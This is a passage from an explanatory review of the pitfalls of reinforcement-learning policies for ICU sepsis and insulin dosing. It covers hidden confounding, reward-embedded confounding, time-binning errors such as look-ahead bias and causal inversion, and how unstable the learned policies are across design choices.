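| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

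The drug lowers mortality in both severity groups, yet 33% of the treated patients die, compared with 20% of the untreated. The drug looks harmful in the overall rates because 80 of the 100 treated patients are severely ill, compared with 20 of the untreated.

An analyst who knows each patient's severity can correct for this. If all 200 patients had received the drug, 40 of the 100 severe patients and 5 of the 100 mild ones would have died, or 22.5% overall. If none had received it, 35% would have died. The analyst can also get the 22.5% with importance weights, counting each treated severe patient 1.25 times and each treated mild patient 5 times. But if the records omit severity, the analyst has only the bottom row, and a program that learned from it would stop giving the drug.

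Sepsis records contain measures of severity, such as lactate and the SOFA score, but adjusting for an imperfect measure removes only part of the bias. Suppose the hospital's records label severity correctly for three in four patients. Among patients labelled severe, 37% of the treated and 31% of the untreated would die. Among those labelled mild, the figures would be 25% and 14%. The drug would still look harmful in both groups after the analyst adjusted for recorded severity.

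### When each treatment changes the next state

Confounding is harder to adjust for when treatment involves a sequence of decisions. A vasopressor given in one four-hour window raises the patient's blood pressure in the next. The doctor uses the new blood pressure to choose the second dose, and it also predicts survival, so an analyst has to adjust for it when estimating the second dose's effect. But the first dose helps the patient partly by raising that blood pressure, so an ordinary regression that holds it constant leaves out some of the first dose's benefit.

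*Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies of intensive-care treatments that change over time, 31 of which used RL. For 16 of the studies, it compared the estimated effects before and after adjustment for confounders that earlier treatment had altered. The estimate changed direction in three studies, moved closer to no effect in eight, moved further from it in two, and barely changed in three.

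RL can handle this complication because it estimates the value of each treatment from the state in which the doctor gave it, and counts later changes in the patient as consequences. A family of statistical techniques called G methods can handle it too. This is an advantage over ordinary regression, but only if the recorded state contains every confounder at every step.

### An assumption that data cannot verify

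Importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and doubly robust estimators all depend on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Among patients with the same recorded history, the dose that doctors choose must be unrelated to how those patients would fare under each possible dose.

The bottom row of the table shows why no statistical test can confirm it. A hospital where doctors give a helpful drug mainly to severe cases could record 33 deaths among the treated and 20 among the untreated. A hospital where doctors choose by tossing a coin and the drug kills 13 patients in every 100 could record the same numbers. If severity is missing, the two sets of records are identical. Telling them apart requires knowing how the doctors made their decisions, so Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to ask clinicians whether the state lacks anything important.

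Intensive-care records probably leave out information that affects treatment. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that clinicians rely on how patients look and what they say, which rarely enters the database. Emergency patients often arrive with no previous record at the hospital. Some have undiagnosed conditions, such as heart failure, that can delay the recognition of sepsis and therefore the first antibiotics.

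Smit and colleagues, who include the AI Clinician's lead developer, found that 25 of the 79 studies never mentioned the assumption and only 20 tried to check for violations. RL studies left out causal assumptions more often than studies using G methods. Of the 26 RL studies with real patient data, 13 evaluated their policies with the curve of mortality against distance from the recommended dose, and nine of those reported no other evaluation. Smit and colleagues recommend avoiding the curve.

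Summarizing a patient's data can also hide a confounder that a nurse recorded. The AI Clinician reduced each four-hour window to a cluster number, so two patients with different lactate levels could share a state even though their doctors had seen the difference and acted on it. Gottesman and colleagues tested the effect of clustering by grouping patients into 100 clusters several times, with a different random start each time. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with that first policy fell to 14%. Some of this disagreement is probably noise from small clusters, but when policies recommend different treatments for the same patient, at most one of them can be the best.

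The state can also leave out the patient's recent past. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, tested whether earlier measurements of sepsis patients in MIMIC-III helped predict the next state once the current one was known. Adding the previous time step improved the predictions at 13 of 17 steps, and adding the one before that improved them at 8 of 16. Doctors can see whether a patient's blood pressure has been rising or falling, and presumably dose accordingly. If the state covers only the current window, as the AI Clinician's does, that trend becomes a hidden confounder.

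### Checking whether the groups are comparable

In a randomised trial, the treated and untreated groups have roughly the same average age, blood pressure and other characteristics. A covariate balance check tests whether the same is true of groups drawn from patient records. The analyst estimates how likely each patient was to receive their treatment, weights the patients accordingly, and compares the groups' characteristics. In the table above, 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients are severely ill. After weighting, the share is 50% in both groups, so they are balanced on severity.

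Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied the check to the standard sepsis set-up, which has 25 possible actions at each of up to 18 four-hour steps. They compared groups of patients who had received different sequences of doses. There are 625 possible sequences after two steps and 15,625 after three, so most groups soon contain very few patients or none. The weights became so extreme that some calculations produced numbers too large for the computer to store.

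On held-out patients, weighting made the groups more alike for the first two steps, or eight hours, but generally less alike after that. When the researchers reduced the choice to five levels of fluid, weighting made the groups more alike for the first four steps.

The groups also failed a stricter test, which required the remaining standardised difference to be below 0.25. This failure means little because Spear and colleagues divided each difference by its standard error, rather than by the standard deviation as is usual. On their scale, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.8 even in a large randomised trial.

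Two common methods for limiting extreme weights both made balance appear better than it was. Clipping sets a maximum weight. Late in a stay, nearly every patient's weight reaches it, so all patients count equally and the weighted comparison becomes the unweighted one. The Hájek method rescales the weights as weighted importance sampling does, so the only patient to receive a particular sequence counts fully, however unlikely the sequence was. With either method, weighting seemed to improve balance throughout the stay, but the apparent improvement shrank towards zero as the weights stopped having any effect.

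Spear and colleagues offer two possible explanations for these results. Published sepsis policies may have a high risk of bias from hidden confounders or a poor model of how doctors choose doses. Or the existing checks may be too noisy to assess such long sequences. In either case, they argue, nobody can conclude that the studies are statistically sound.

Their experiments partly support the second reading. When they cut the training data to the size of the test set, balance held for fewer steps, as it had in the test set. A shortage of patients therefore explains at least part of the failure. The result is stronger evidence that the records can't support an 18-step comparison than that a particular confounder is distorting the policies.

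The check can expose a bad model of doctors' behaviour, but passing it would not have shown that the record included every confounder. Spear and colleagues describe it as partly a test for hidden confounding, yet it can compare only recorded variables. If the hospital in the table had recorded age but not severity, the right weights would balance age perfectly and the drug would still look harmful.

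### Prognosis inside the reward

Even when the record includes severity, confounding can make a treatment look effective because the patients who received it already had a good prognosis. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) examined this problem using a Korean stroke registry of 129,033 patients; the main analysis included 44,894 of them. The software chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs, first in the acute phase and again at discharge. Its reward depended mainly on the patient's disability three months later, measured on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

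Disability at three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore trained a second model to predict it from 743 facts known before treatment, and this model explained 70% of the variation between patients. Subtracting the prediction from the reward leaves a measure of whether each patient did better or worse than expected. Rhee then trained and evaluated policies with both kinds of reward, using FQE to estimate their advantage over the physicians:

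| Outcome in the reward | Gain with the raw outcome | Gain with prognosis removed |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at 3 months | +0.0069 (p = 0.048) | +0.0033 (p = 0.132) |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 (p = 0.0002) | +0.0025 (p = 0.291) |
| Disability at 1 year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 (p = 0.001) | −0.0004 (p = 0.843) |

All three gains were statistically significant (p below 0.05) before the subtraction, but none was afterwards. The gains were small even before the subtraction. One point on the disability scale equals 0.167 in these units, so the largest gain was 8% of a point.

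Both policies start with the same patients, so subtracting a number fixed at admission should in principle lower both scores equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. A large change in that difference suggests that the evaluation had credited the policy with differences in prognosis. Rhee calls this reward-embedded confounding.

The three-month comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the adjustment, because the raw reward also included a penalty for death and a bonus for excellent recovery, which the adjusted reward dropped. The one-year result is more convincing, since both versions used only the disability score as the final outcome, and the gain disappeared.

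A standard sensitivity check, the E-value, did not detect the problem. It measures how strongly a factor outside the record would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away, but the distortion here came from recorded severity acting through the reward. The E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was 18.37, which seems very robust, but Rhee's method of calculation inflates it. The method divides the gain by its standard error, so a tiny gain can receive a large E-value if the estimate is precise.

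Subtracting the predicted prognosis may also remove some of the treatment's real benefit. Rhee estimated the loss at no more than 27%. Restoring that much would raise the three-month gain to about 0.0045, still under 3% of a disability point. The method also doesn't protect against hidden confounders. The result comes from stroke patients in specialist hospitals, most of whom already received the recommended drugs, so it doesn't show that sepsis policies have the same flaw. It does give a reason to look for it, since the AI Clinician's reward was also a raw outcome, survival at 90 days, and Rhee notes that its developers reported no check of this kind.

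### How much hidden confounding a conclusion survives

Since nobody can prove that hidden confounding is absent, some researchers ask how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. Namkoong and colleagues measure its strength with a number, gamma (Γ). Γ is the largest factor by which the odds of receiving one treatment rather than another can differ between two patients who look identical in the records but differ in some hidden way. A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2 and one patient has a 50% chance of treatment, the other's chance can be anywhere from 33% to 67%. In the table at the start of this section, the odds of treatment were 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so leaving out severity would give a Γ of 16.

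Small amounts of confounding grow quickly when they affect every decision. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has no effect. Half the patients have a hidden trait that guarantees a good outcome, and doctors are slightly more likely to treat those patients. With a Γ of 2, the chance of treatment at each step could be 59% for patients with the trait and 41% for the rest. After one step, the treated group contains 1.4 patients with the trait for every one without it. After 13 steps, the average length of stay in the sepsis data, the ratio among patients treated at every step is about 90 to 1. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) would then estimate a 99% success rate for treating at every step, when the true rate is 50%, and adding more records would not correct the error.

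Limits that allow for this much confounding are hard to compute and usually too wide to be useful. Namkoong and colleagues therefore developed a method for cases where a hidden factor directly affects only one decision. For a chosen Γ, the method calculates the policy's value under the least favourable explanation of the data that Γ permits. This gives a lower limit, and a similar calculation gives an upper one. The analyst raises Γ until the better policy's lower limit meets the other policy's upper limit.

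They demonstrated the method on a sepsis simulator with five decisions. One policy gave antibiotics on arrival and the other did not, and both acted optimally afterwards. An unrecorded factor influenced the simulated doctors' first decision. With Γ set at 2, standard evaluation exaggerated the benefit of early antibiotics. In a second test the true Γ was 5, and the new limits still showed that early antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder method, which multiplies or divides the importance weights by Γ, became inconclusive at an assumed Γ of 1.75.

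The conclusion about antibiotics therefore held under more confounding than the simulation contained. Sepsis dosing is a much harder case, because bedside impressions can influence every dose, and the researchers found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps. Their method is more useful for rejecting a claim than for confirming one. A policy that loses its advantage when only one decision is confounded would also lose it when several are, but if the advantage remains, the analyst still needs a reason to believe that the real Γ is below the threshold. Namkoong and colleagues warn that users may trust the limits too much, and recommend confirming high-risk results in a small live evaluation.

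Bruns-Smith and Zhou allowed hidden confounding at every step and applied their method to the records of sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. To make the problem manageable, they assumed that a hidden factor depends on the past only through the current recorded state. Their measure of confounding, lambda (Λ), resembles Γ but compares a patient's true odds of treatment with the odds estimated from the record alone. To find plausible values of Λ, they removed recorded variables one at a time and measured how much the estimated odds changed. The odds changed by a factor of at most 1.42 in 90% of cases and at most 2.48 in 99%.

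As Bruns-Smith and Zhou raised Λ from 1 to 2.5, the policy recommended fluids alone to fewer patients and vasopressors to more. An unrecorded factor no stronger than some of the recorded ones could therefore change which treatment the software recommends. This does not show that vasopressors are better, because the policy was optimized for the worst case the assumptions allow, and the ARISE FLUIDS trial found no survival gain from an early shift towards vasopressors. The method also does not account for persistent hidden factors, such as a patient's medical history or income. For those, they recommend collecting better data or using a different kind of model.

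Assuming the same strength of confounding for every patient can also mislead. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) reports tests in the same sepsis simulator, with diabetes as the hidden factor. Ignoring the confounding gave inaccurate estimates. A substitute measure of its strength worked well for diabetic patients but was too high for non-diabetic patients, so the method underestimated the improvements available to the non-diabetic group.

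### Variables missing when the software is used

Some confounders are in the training records but unavailable to the software when it treats a new patient. For example, a hospital might forbid the software to use income, or the software might not receive a test result. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026), Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues studied how to train and evaluate policies in this situation.

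When the training data include a variable that the software won't have in use, a common response is to delete it so that training matches use. If the variable influenced both doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes, deleting it creates a hidden confounder. Kim and colleagues keep it in the training data and use it to estimate how likely doctors were to give each treatment and how much reward each treatment would bring. In the importance weight, they calculate the doctors' probability of giving a treatment from the full record, and the new policy's probability from only the variables the software will have.

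Suppose the records in the hospital table include severity, but the software will not have access to it. The software can still follow a policy of treating everyone. An evaluator who uses severity in the weights gets that policy's correct mortality of 22.5%, while one who deletes severity gets 33% and concludes that treating nobody would be better.

Even when the evaluation is correct, the software may make worse decisions because it lacks the variable. This doesn't happen in the hospital example, because the drug helps severe and mild patients alike. To measure the effect in other cases, Kim and colleagues train one policy with the missing variables and one without, then compare the two policies' values on separate data. They tried this in a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, withholding the disease subtype, a cognitive test score and four biomarkers. Making the subtype available raised the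 policy's value by 6.05 on average, while the other five variables added almost nothing.

Correcting the weights made little difference in that simulator. In simpler artificial data with stronger confounding, policies trained without the correction performed worse, and their confidence intervals usually missed the true value. A hospital could use the same comparison to decide which measurements are worth supplying to a dosing program. The method assumes that the training records contain every confounder, so it cannot account for what a doctor noticed at the bedside but never wrote down.

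## Errors in the timing of the data

Some of the patient information the software lacked was in the hospital's records. Intensive-care databases record the time of each blood pressure reading and each change of dose, but before training, most researchers merge these entries into windows of equal length, a step known as binning. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that used offline RL and found that 43 had converted their data to regular intervals. Binning discards the order of events within each window, so a fall in blood pressure that prompted a treatment can look like a result of it.

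### How a four-hour window hides a crisis

Consider an imaginary patient whose MAP averaged 74 mmHg between 04:00 and 08:00 without a vasopressor. The next four hours go like this:

| Time | MAP (mmHg) | Norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 72 | None |
| 08:40 | 54 | None |
| 08:50 | No reading | Doctor starts 0.10 µg/kg/min |
| 09:10 | 68 | 0.10 µg/kg/min |
| 10:30 | 72 | 0.10 µg/kg/min |
| 11:30 | 73 | 0.10 µg/kg/min |

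The AI Clinician's developers averaged the blood pressures in each window and kept the highest vasopressor dose. Their method would reduce this table to a MAP of 68 and a norepinephrine dose of 0.10. Since 68 is above the usual minimum of 65, the patient appears to have received a vasopressor at a normal blood pressure. The averaged record no longer shows the reading of 54 that was the reason for the drug.

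Jeter and colleagues described this sequence in their 2019 critique and warned that the AI Clinician could learn from it to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Vasopressors act almost immediately, so a four-hour window is far longer than the response it is meant to capture. Jeter and colleagues used one-hour windows in their own reconstruction of the system. For the patient above, the first window would show an average MAP of 63 along with the norepinephrine, so the pressure would at least look low.

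Komorowski and colleagues replied that the four-hour step was a trade-off with the availability of data, and that later versions might use a shorter interval. They also argued that a system built to react quickly to falling blood pressure would only automate what treatment guidelines already recommend, without determining how much fluid a particular patient needs or when to start a vasopressor.

Shorter windows would contain fewer measurements, and many would have no new laboratory results. A four-hour window may be short enough for studying how much fluid a patient should receive over a day. But it is a problem for studying when to start a vasopressor, because it mixes the patient's condition before the drug with the drug's effect.

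### A state measured after the treatment

Shorter windows reduce this mixing but don't remove it if the state and the action still come from the same window. Tang, Yao and colleagues examined this problem in *Off by a beat* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). When researchers summarise a patient at the end of a window and pair the summary with treatment given during it, the state includes measurements taken after the treatment began. A program at the bedside has to recommend a dose before anyone gives it, so it won't have those measurements. This use of future information is called look-ahead bias.

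The bias can distort what an algorithm learns in both directions. Patients who respond well to a vasopressor have a normal average blood pressure, so the drug appears to work well in people who hardly needed it. Patients who receive a vasopressor and still have a very low average are often those in whom the drug failed. Many of them die, so the algorithm could learn that vasopressors are a poor choice at low blood pressure, which is when doctors most need them.

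The correction is to shift the treatments by one step, so that every measurement in the state comes before the treatment paired with it. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) defines this shift for windows that begin at times t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on. The state s_k summarises what clinicians recorded up to t_{k+1}, and the action a_k is the treatment given from t_{k+1} to t_{k+2}.

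Suppose the imaginary patient's MAP averaged 76 between 12:00 and 16:00. The two methods turn the same norepinephrine dose into different lessons:

| Pairing | State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same window | MAP 68 (08:00–12:00) | 0.10 (08:00–12:00) | MAP 76 (12:00–16:00) |
| Shifted by one step | MAP 74 (04:00–08:00) | 0.10 (08:00–12:00) | MAP 68 (08:00–12:00) |

### When the cause appears after the effect

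The shifted row of the table is also misleading, because it shows a patient with a healthy pressure of 74 who received norepinephrine and whose pressure then fell to 68. In reality, the pressure first fell to 54, and the drug then raised it. The drop and the doctor's response happened within ten minutes of each other, so both were recorded in the same window, and the shift moved the drop to the outcome side of the record.

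Frost and colleagues call this causal inversion and measured how often it happens. They searched the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the MIMIC database, for abnormal blood glucose readings followed by a matching change in insulin. They found 39,342 cases in which a nurse or doctor raised the dose after a high reading, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which someone reduced or stopped insulin after a low reading, with a median delay of 8 minutes. They then binned the data, taking each state from the window before the action, as Tang and colleagues recommend.

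Binning reversed the apparent order of cause and effect in more than 70% of these pairs. The share was high even with one-hour windows and rose with longer ones. The delays roughly account for this. If windows start at random times, two events 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour window and a 94% chance with four-hour windows. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and made separate insulin changes look like one decision.

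These figures concern insulin, so they do not directly give the rate for sepsis. But doctors probably respond to a collapse in blood pressure at least as quickly as to a high glucose reading, so the same problem is likely to affect vasopressors. It should matter less for slower decisions, such as whether to keep giving fluid to a patient who has been stable all day.

Causal inversion also creates a hidden confounder. The fall to 54 influenced both the decision to give norepinephrine and the patient's chance of survival, but the state from the earlier window doesn't contain it.

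### A trial on virtual patients

To find out whether these errors make policies worse, Frost and colleagues tried the policies out in the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies before human trials of automated insulin delivery. Their version has 30 virtual patients: 10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children. They used 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for the final test.

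An RL program trained inside the simulator stood in for a competent but imperfect clinician. It could change the insulin dose only at irregular intervals, chosen at random between 10 minutes and two hours. The researchers recorded 10 million ten-minute steps of its treatment and made four versions of the data. One kept the original decision times. Another treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, even when the previous dose had continued. The other two used two-hour and four-hour windows.

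The researchers trained three offline algorithms on each version of the data, repeating the training 50 times for each combination. One algorithm imitated the simulated clinician. The other two, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, were designed to improve on the clinician's decisions while staying close to treatments in the data. The researchers then let the resulting policies treat the test patients.

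Both improving algorithms clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when trained on data with the original times. Performance fell as the processing became coarser. After four-hour binning, every policy did worse than the simulated clinician whose data it had learned from, and some scored up to 60% lower than policies trained on the original times. Among the processed data, only the ten-minute steps produced any improvement on the clinician, and that improvement was modest and occurred with only one algorithm. Results in a simple navigation game followed a similar pattern.

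The score reflected time spent at a healthy glucose level, with a large penalty if glucose became so extreme that the simulation ended early. Only the policies trained on unprocessed data consistently improved on both counts. Binning therefore worsened outcomes that clinicians would care about, at least in virtual patients.

The size of the effect would probably be different in a real hospital. The simulated clinician's decision times did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas doctors return sooner to patients who worry them. The simulator also supplied only glucose, insulin, carbohydrate intake and the time of day, so averaging each reading removed a large part of the software's information. A sepsis program has dozens of measurements, some of which might still show signs of a crisis. Frost and colleagues also tested only algorithms that learn without a model of the patient, while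 the AI Clinician calculates its policy from a table of transition probabilities. A table built from binned records would contain the same inverted sequences, but the experiment did not measure how much they would harm a policy calculated that way.

### Why evaluation misses the fault

The researchers also tested whether a standard evaluation would have revealed the problem, by comparing the predictions of fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) with the results on the virtual patients. FQE was reasonably accurate for the improving algorithms on the original data and the ten-minute steps. For policies trained on binned data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved. A researcher with only the binned records would have seen a clear improvement, although there was none.

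FQE failed because it learned from the same altered histories as the policies. If the processed data make a harmful dose look beneficial, the policy learns to recommend it and the evaluation model learns to rate it highly. Testing on new patients does not help when their records were processed the same way. This applies to the AI Clinician's second database, since its developers also divided those patients' stays into four-hour windows.

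Importance sampling can fail in the same way. Suppose software trained on same-window pairs learns to give norepinephrine at a MAP of 68. The patient in the first table appears to match this rule, so the evaluator counts the patient's survival in the software's favour. But the doctor gave the drug at a MAP of 54. At the bedside, the software would also give norepinephrine to patients whose MAP had been 68 for hours. The evaluation has therefore scored the doctor's rule for treating a collapse in pressure rather than the rule the hospital would be using.

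A larger database cannot solve this. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove that, for a single treatment decision, when different patient histories are merged into one record, an evaluator can be sure of recovering a policy's value only if all those histories have the same importance weight for each action. If the weights differ, more data of the same kind cannot separate the merged histories.

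For example, suppose a group of patients all had an average MAP of 74 in the previous window, and doctors give a vasopressor to 90% of those whose pressure then collapses and to 5% of the others. To evaluate a policy of treating everyone, an evaluator must weight each treated patient by 1/0.9, or about 1.1, if their pressure collapsed, and by 1/0.05, or 20, if it didn't. Binned records don't show which patients belong to which group. Under Lee and colleagues' worst-case formula, the survival rate from treating everyone could be uncertain by as much as 89 percentage points, even if the evaluator knew both treatment probabilities exactly. Real data would usually leave a narrower range, since the worst case requires an unfortunate mix of patients and outcomes.

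### Comparing steps of one, two, four and eight hours

Most sepsis researchers have adopted the AI Clinician's four-hour step. Of the 13 earlier papers on RL for sepsis that Sun and Tang list, nine used four-hour steps only. Sun and Tang count ten because they include Jeter and colleagues, who used one-hour steps. Some researchers still use longer steps. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* used 24-hour steps to make the data more complete, and lists as a limitation that these may miss rapid deterioration and increases in vasopressors.

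Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, all with the shifted alignment. They used a neural network to summarise each patient's whole history, and limited the learner to treatments that doctors were reasonably likely to choose. Each survivor counted for 100 points and each death for none, so a policy's score is roughly a survival percentage, and the doctors' score was 94.09.

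Comparing policies with different steps is awkward, because a policy that chooses doses every hour and one that chooses every eight hours would normally be tested on different versions of the data. Sun and Tang therefore tested policies of every step length on data of every step length. They picked one policy for each combination, using a separate set of patients to make the choice. These are the scores from weighted importance sampling for their more stable version of the algorithm:

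| Policy's step | 1-hour data | 2-hour data | 4-hour data | 8-hour data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Effective sample size | 26–50 | 45–81 | 144–163 | 306–341 |

They concluded that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall. Only the two-hour policies scored above the doctors on all four versions of the data. But the differences are small and most of the confidence intervals overlap. The highest score in the table, 97.6, has an effective sample size of 26 from a test set of about 2,750 stays. In another version of the algorithm, which used a neural network to estimate the doctors' behaviour during training, the eight-hour policies had the highest scores on one-, two- and four-hour data, with effective sample sizes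 of 16, 2 and 19.

The comparison also gives short steps little chance to show their main advantage, which is that the dose can be adjusted as the patient changes. Four-hour data do not record changes within each window, so a one-hour policy could choose only the first hour's dose, which the researchers then repeated for the remaining three hours. This is probably why the policies look so alike on the four-hour data.

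Shorter steps describe the treatment more faithfully but make its value harder to estimate. The bottom row of the table shows why researchers have been reluctant to give up long steps. An 80-hour stay contains 20 decisions at four-hour steps and 80 at one-hour steps. If a policy agreed with the doctors 90% of the time at each step, it would agree throughout the stay for 12% of patients with four-hour steps and 0.02% with one-hour steps. Agreement at each step should be somewhat higher with short steps, since doses often continue unchanged from one hour to the next, but the number of informative patients still falls sharply.

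Sun and Tang judged their policies only by off-policy evaluation on binned records, the kind of test that failed to detect the damage in Frost and colleagues' experiment, so the similar scores don't show that four-hour steps are harmless. Even their one-hour data would contain many inverted pairs if doctors respond to falling blood pressure as fast as they do to high glucose.

### Keeping the original decision times

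An alternative is to keep each decision at the time it was made. Standard RL assumes a Markov decision process with a fixed interval between steps. A semi-Markov decision process allows the interval to vary, so a dose that a doctor changed after 20 minutes and one that continued for three hours each count as one decision, recorded with its duration.

The mathematics changes very little. The ordinary target multiplies the value of the next state by γ, however much time has passed. The semi-Markov target is

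r + γ^Δt V(s′),

where Δt is the time until the next decision, V(s′) is the value of the state at that point, and r adds up the discounted rewards earned in between. With a discount factor of 0.99 for every ten minutes, the value of the next state is multiplied by 0.97 after a half-hour interval and by 0.83 after three hours. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* gives a formal way to make this change to nearly any offline method that works by estimating values, so researchers don't have to invent new algorithms to use it.

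In Frost and colleagues' experiment, the semi-Markov method produced the policies that outperformed the simulated clinician. The results also suggest that it has an advantage over using very short steps. Policies trained on ten-minute steps chose doses on the basis that each could be corrected ten minutes later, which is unsafe if nobody returns for two hours. These policies did worse than expected even when they could adjust the dose every ten minutes. The researchers suspect that splitting a two-hour infusion into twelve decisions gives the software twelve chances to make an error that leads to further errors.

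Modelling the varying intervals between visits is still rare. Of the seven studies in Frost and colleagues' review that had not resampled their data, only one did so. Three had data that were already regular, and three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced.

Applying it to sepsis would be harder than in the simulator, where the data marked every decision. A hospital database shows when a doctor changed a norepinephrine infusion, but usually not when a doctor looked at the patient and decided to leave it alone. If researchers count only the changes as decisions, the software has few examples of doctors choosing to wait. The timing of decisions is also related to how stable the patient is, because doctors check unstable patients more often. A program trained on these decisions would need someone at the bedside to consult it at similar moments, or its own rule for when to reconsider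 the dose.

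## Repeating the studies with other design choices and other hospitals

Researchers make many choices before training starts, including the time step, which measurements describe the patient, which treatments the software can recommend, what earns a reward and which algorithm to use. Several options are usually defensible for each. If a policy has captured something real about sepsis, most of its advice should stay the same when researchers make different reasonable choices, and much of it should stay the same at another hospital.

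### Different advice from the same records

In the clustering test by Gottesman and colleagues, restarting the clustering algorithm changed most of the treatment advice, even though the patients and the method stayed the same. The policies' 26% agreement was still well above the 4% expected from picking at random among 25 equally likely treatments, so they had something in common.

The lower figure of 14% compares policies built on 200 clusters with one built on 100, so it does not show that finer clusters are less stable. In both figures, neighbouring dose levels also count as complete disagreement, so some of the conflicting doses may have been close. Even so, the 499 models the AI Clinician's developers discarded may well have given different advice to many of the same patients.

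An algorithm's recommendations also depend on which treatments it can choose from. When Gottesman and colleagues let an algorithm decide only when to put a patient on a breathing tube, it recommended the tube noticeably more often than doctors used it. The algorithm had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and the tube was the only treatment it could recommend. Once the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the options, the excess disappeared. The AI Clinician could choose only fluids and vasopressors, so it may have recommended them for some patients who needed something else, such as a different antibiotic.

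### Five changes to one deep-learning model

A neural network can take in measurements without clustering them, but it requires other design choices. In 2020, Lu, Shahn and colleagues varied these choices one at a time in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* They began with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each treatment for a given patient, and trained it on records from 7,956 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, using one-hour steps. A second network, an LSTM, condensed each patient's history into a set of numbers that served as the state. The reward at each step depended on how much the patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days had fallen.

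The researchers then tried these changes:

- replacing the LSTM with a GRU, a similar network that performs about as well on many tasks
- removing past treatment from the state
- lengthening the step to four hours
- rewarding long-term survival and recovery instead of short-term changes in risk
- restarting the training from different random seeds, which set the network's initial values.

They compared how often each version recommended each dose. These are the shares of time steps with any vasopressor or any fluid:

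| Version | Some vasopressor | Some fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, one-hour steps | 16% | 40% |
| LSTM (starting point) | 60% | 32% |
| GRU | 77% | 39% |
| LSTM without past treatment | 100% | almost 100% |
| GRU without past treatment | 99% | 100% |
| Doctors, four-hour steps | 26% | 49% |
| LSTM, four-hour steps | 71% | 68% |

Removing past treatment from the state had the largest effect. The LSTM version then recommended one of the two highest fluid levels at practically every hour of every patient's stay, which Lu and colleagues call "an obviously harmful strategy". They reason that the harm from fluids and vasopressors builds up with the total dose, so doctors hold back when a patient has already had a lot, and such patients also tend to do worse. Without data on earlier doses, the software compares heavily treated patients who are now receiving little with patients at an earlier stage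 of treatment, which makes more treatment look better than it is. All three earlier deep-learning systems for sepsis that Lu and colleagues reviewed left past treatment out of the state.

This result at least suggests a correction. The choice between the LSTM and the GRU determined whether the software recommended a vasopressor in 60% or 77% of time steps, but that difference suggests no correction because clinical knowledge gives no reason to prefer either network.

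The longer time step more than doubled the share of steps in which the LSTM version recommended fluid, from 32% to 68%. A small part of the increase is expected because a longer window is more likely to contain some treatment. The doctors' own share rose from 40% to 49%.

The long-term rewards also led to more high doses of fluid. With one of them, the software recommended the highest level 40% of the time, compared with 13% at the starting point. But the printed formula for this reward can give a higher value to a death than to survival. A patient who survives for a year gets log(1 + (24 − Y)/C), where Y is the final SOFA score and C is a constant, and a patient who dies after a fraction h of the year gets log(1 + h). With C at 100, as in this version, the reward is 0.18 for a survivor with a final SOFA score of 4 and 0.41 for a patient who dies after six months. If the researchers trained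 the software with the formula as printed, the training would have favored some deaths over survival, and the heavy use of fluid would be weak evidence about long-term rewards in general.

Changing only the random seed altered how often the software recommended each vasopressor dose, while the policies' estimated values stayed similar. Lu and colleagues concluded that the software provides no way to tell which of these policies is better. The policies did differ from doctors' practice in the same broad way in every run.

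The effect of the seed also makes the other comparisons less certain. For most versions, the researchers trained five policies and kept the one with the highest doubly robust estimate, so part of the gap between the LSTM and the GRU may come from which seeds were selected. The paper's narrow confidence intervals do not include this variation because they come from resampling the test patients. However, policies with similar totals may still disagree, since two policies that each recommend vasopressors 60% of the time may recommend them for different patients.

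### When random doses beat the doctors

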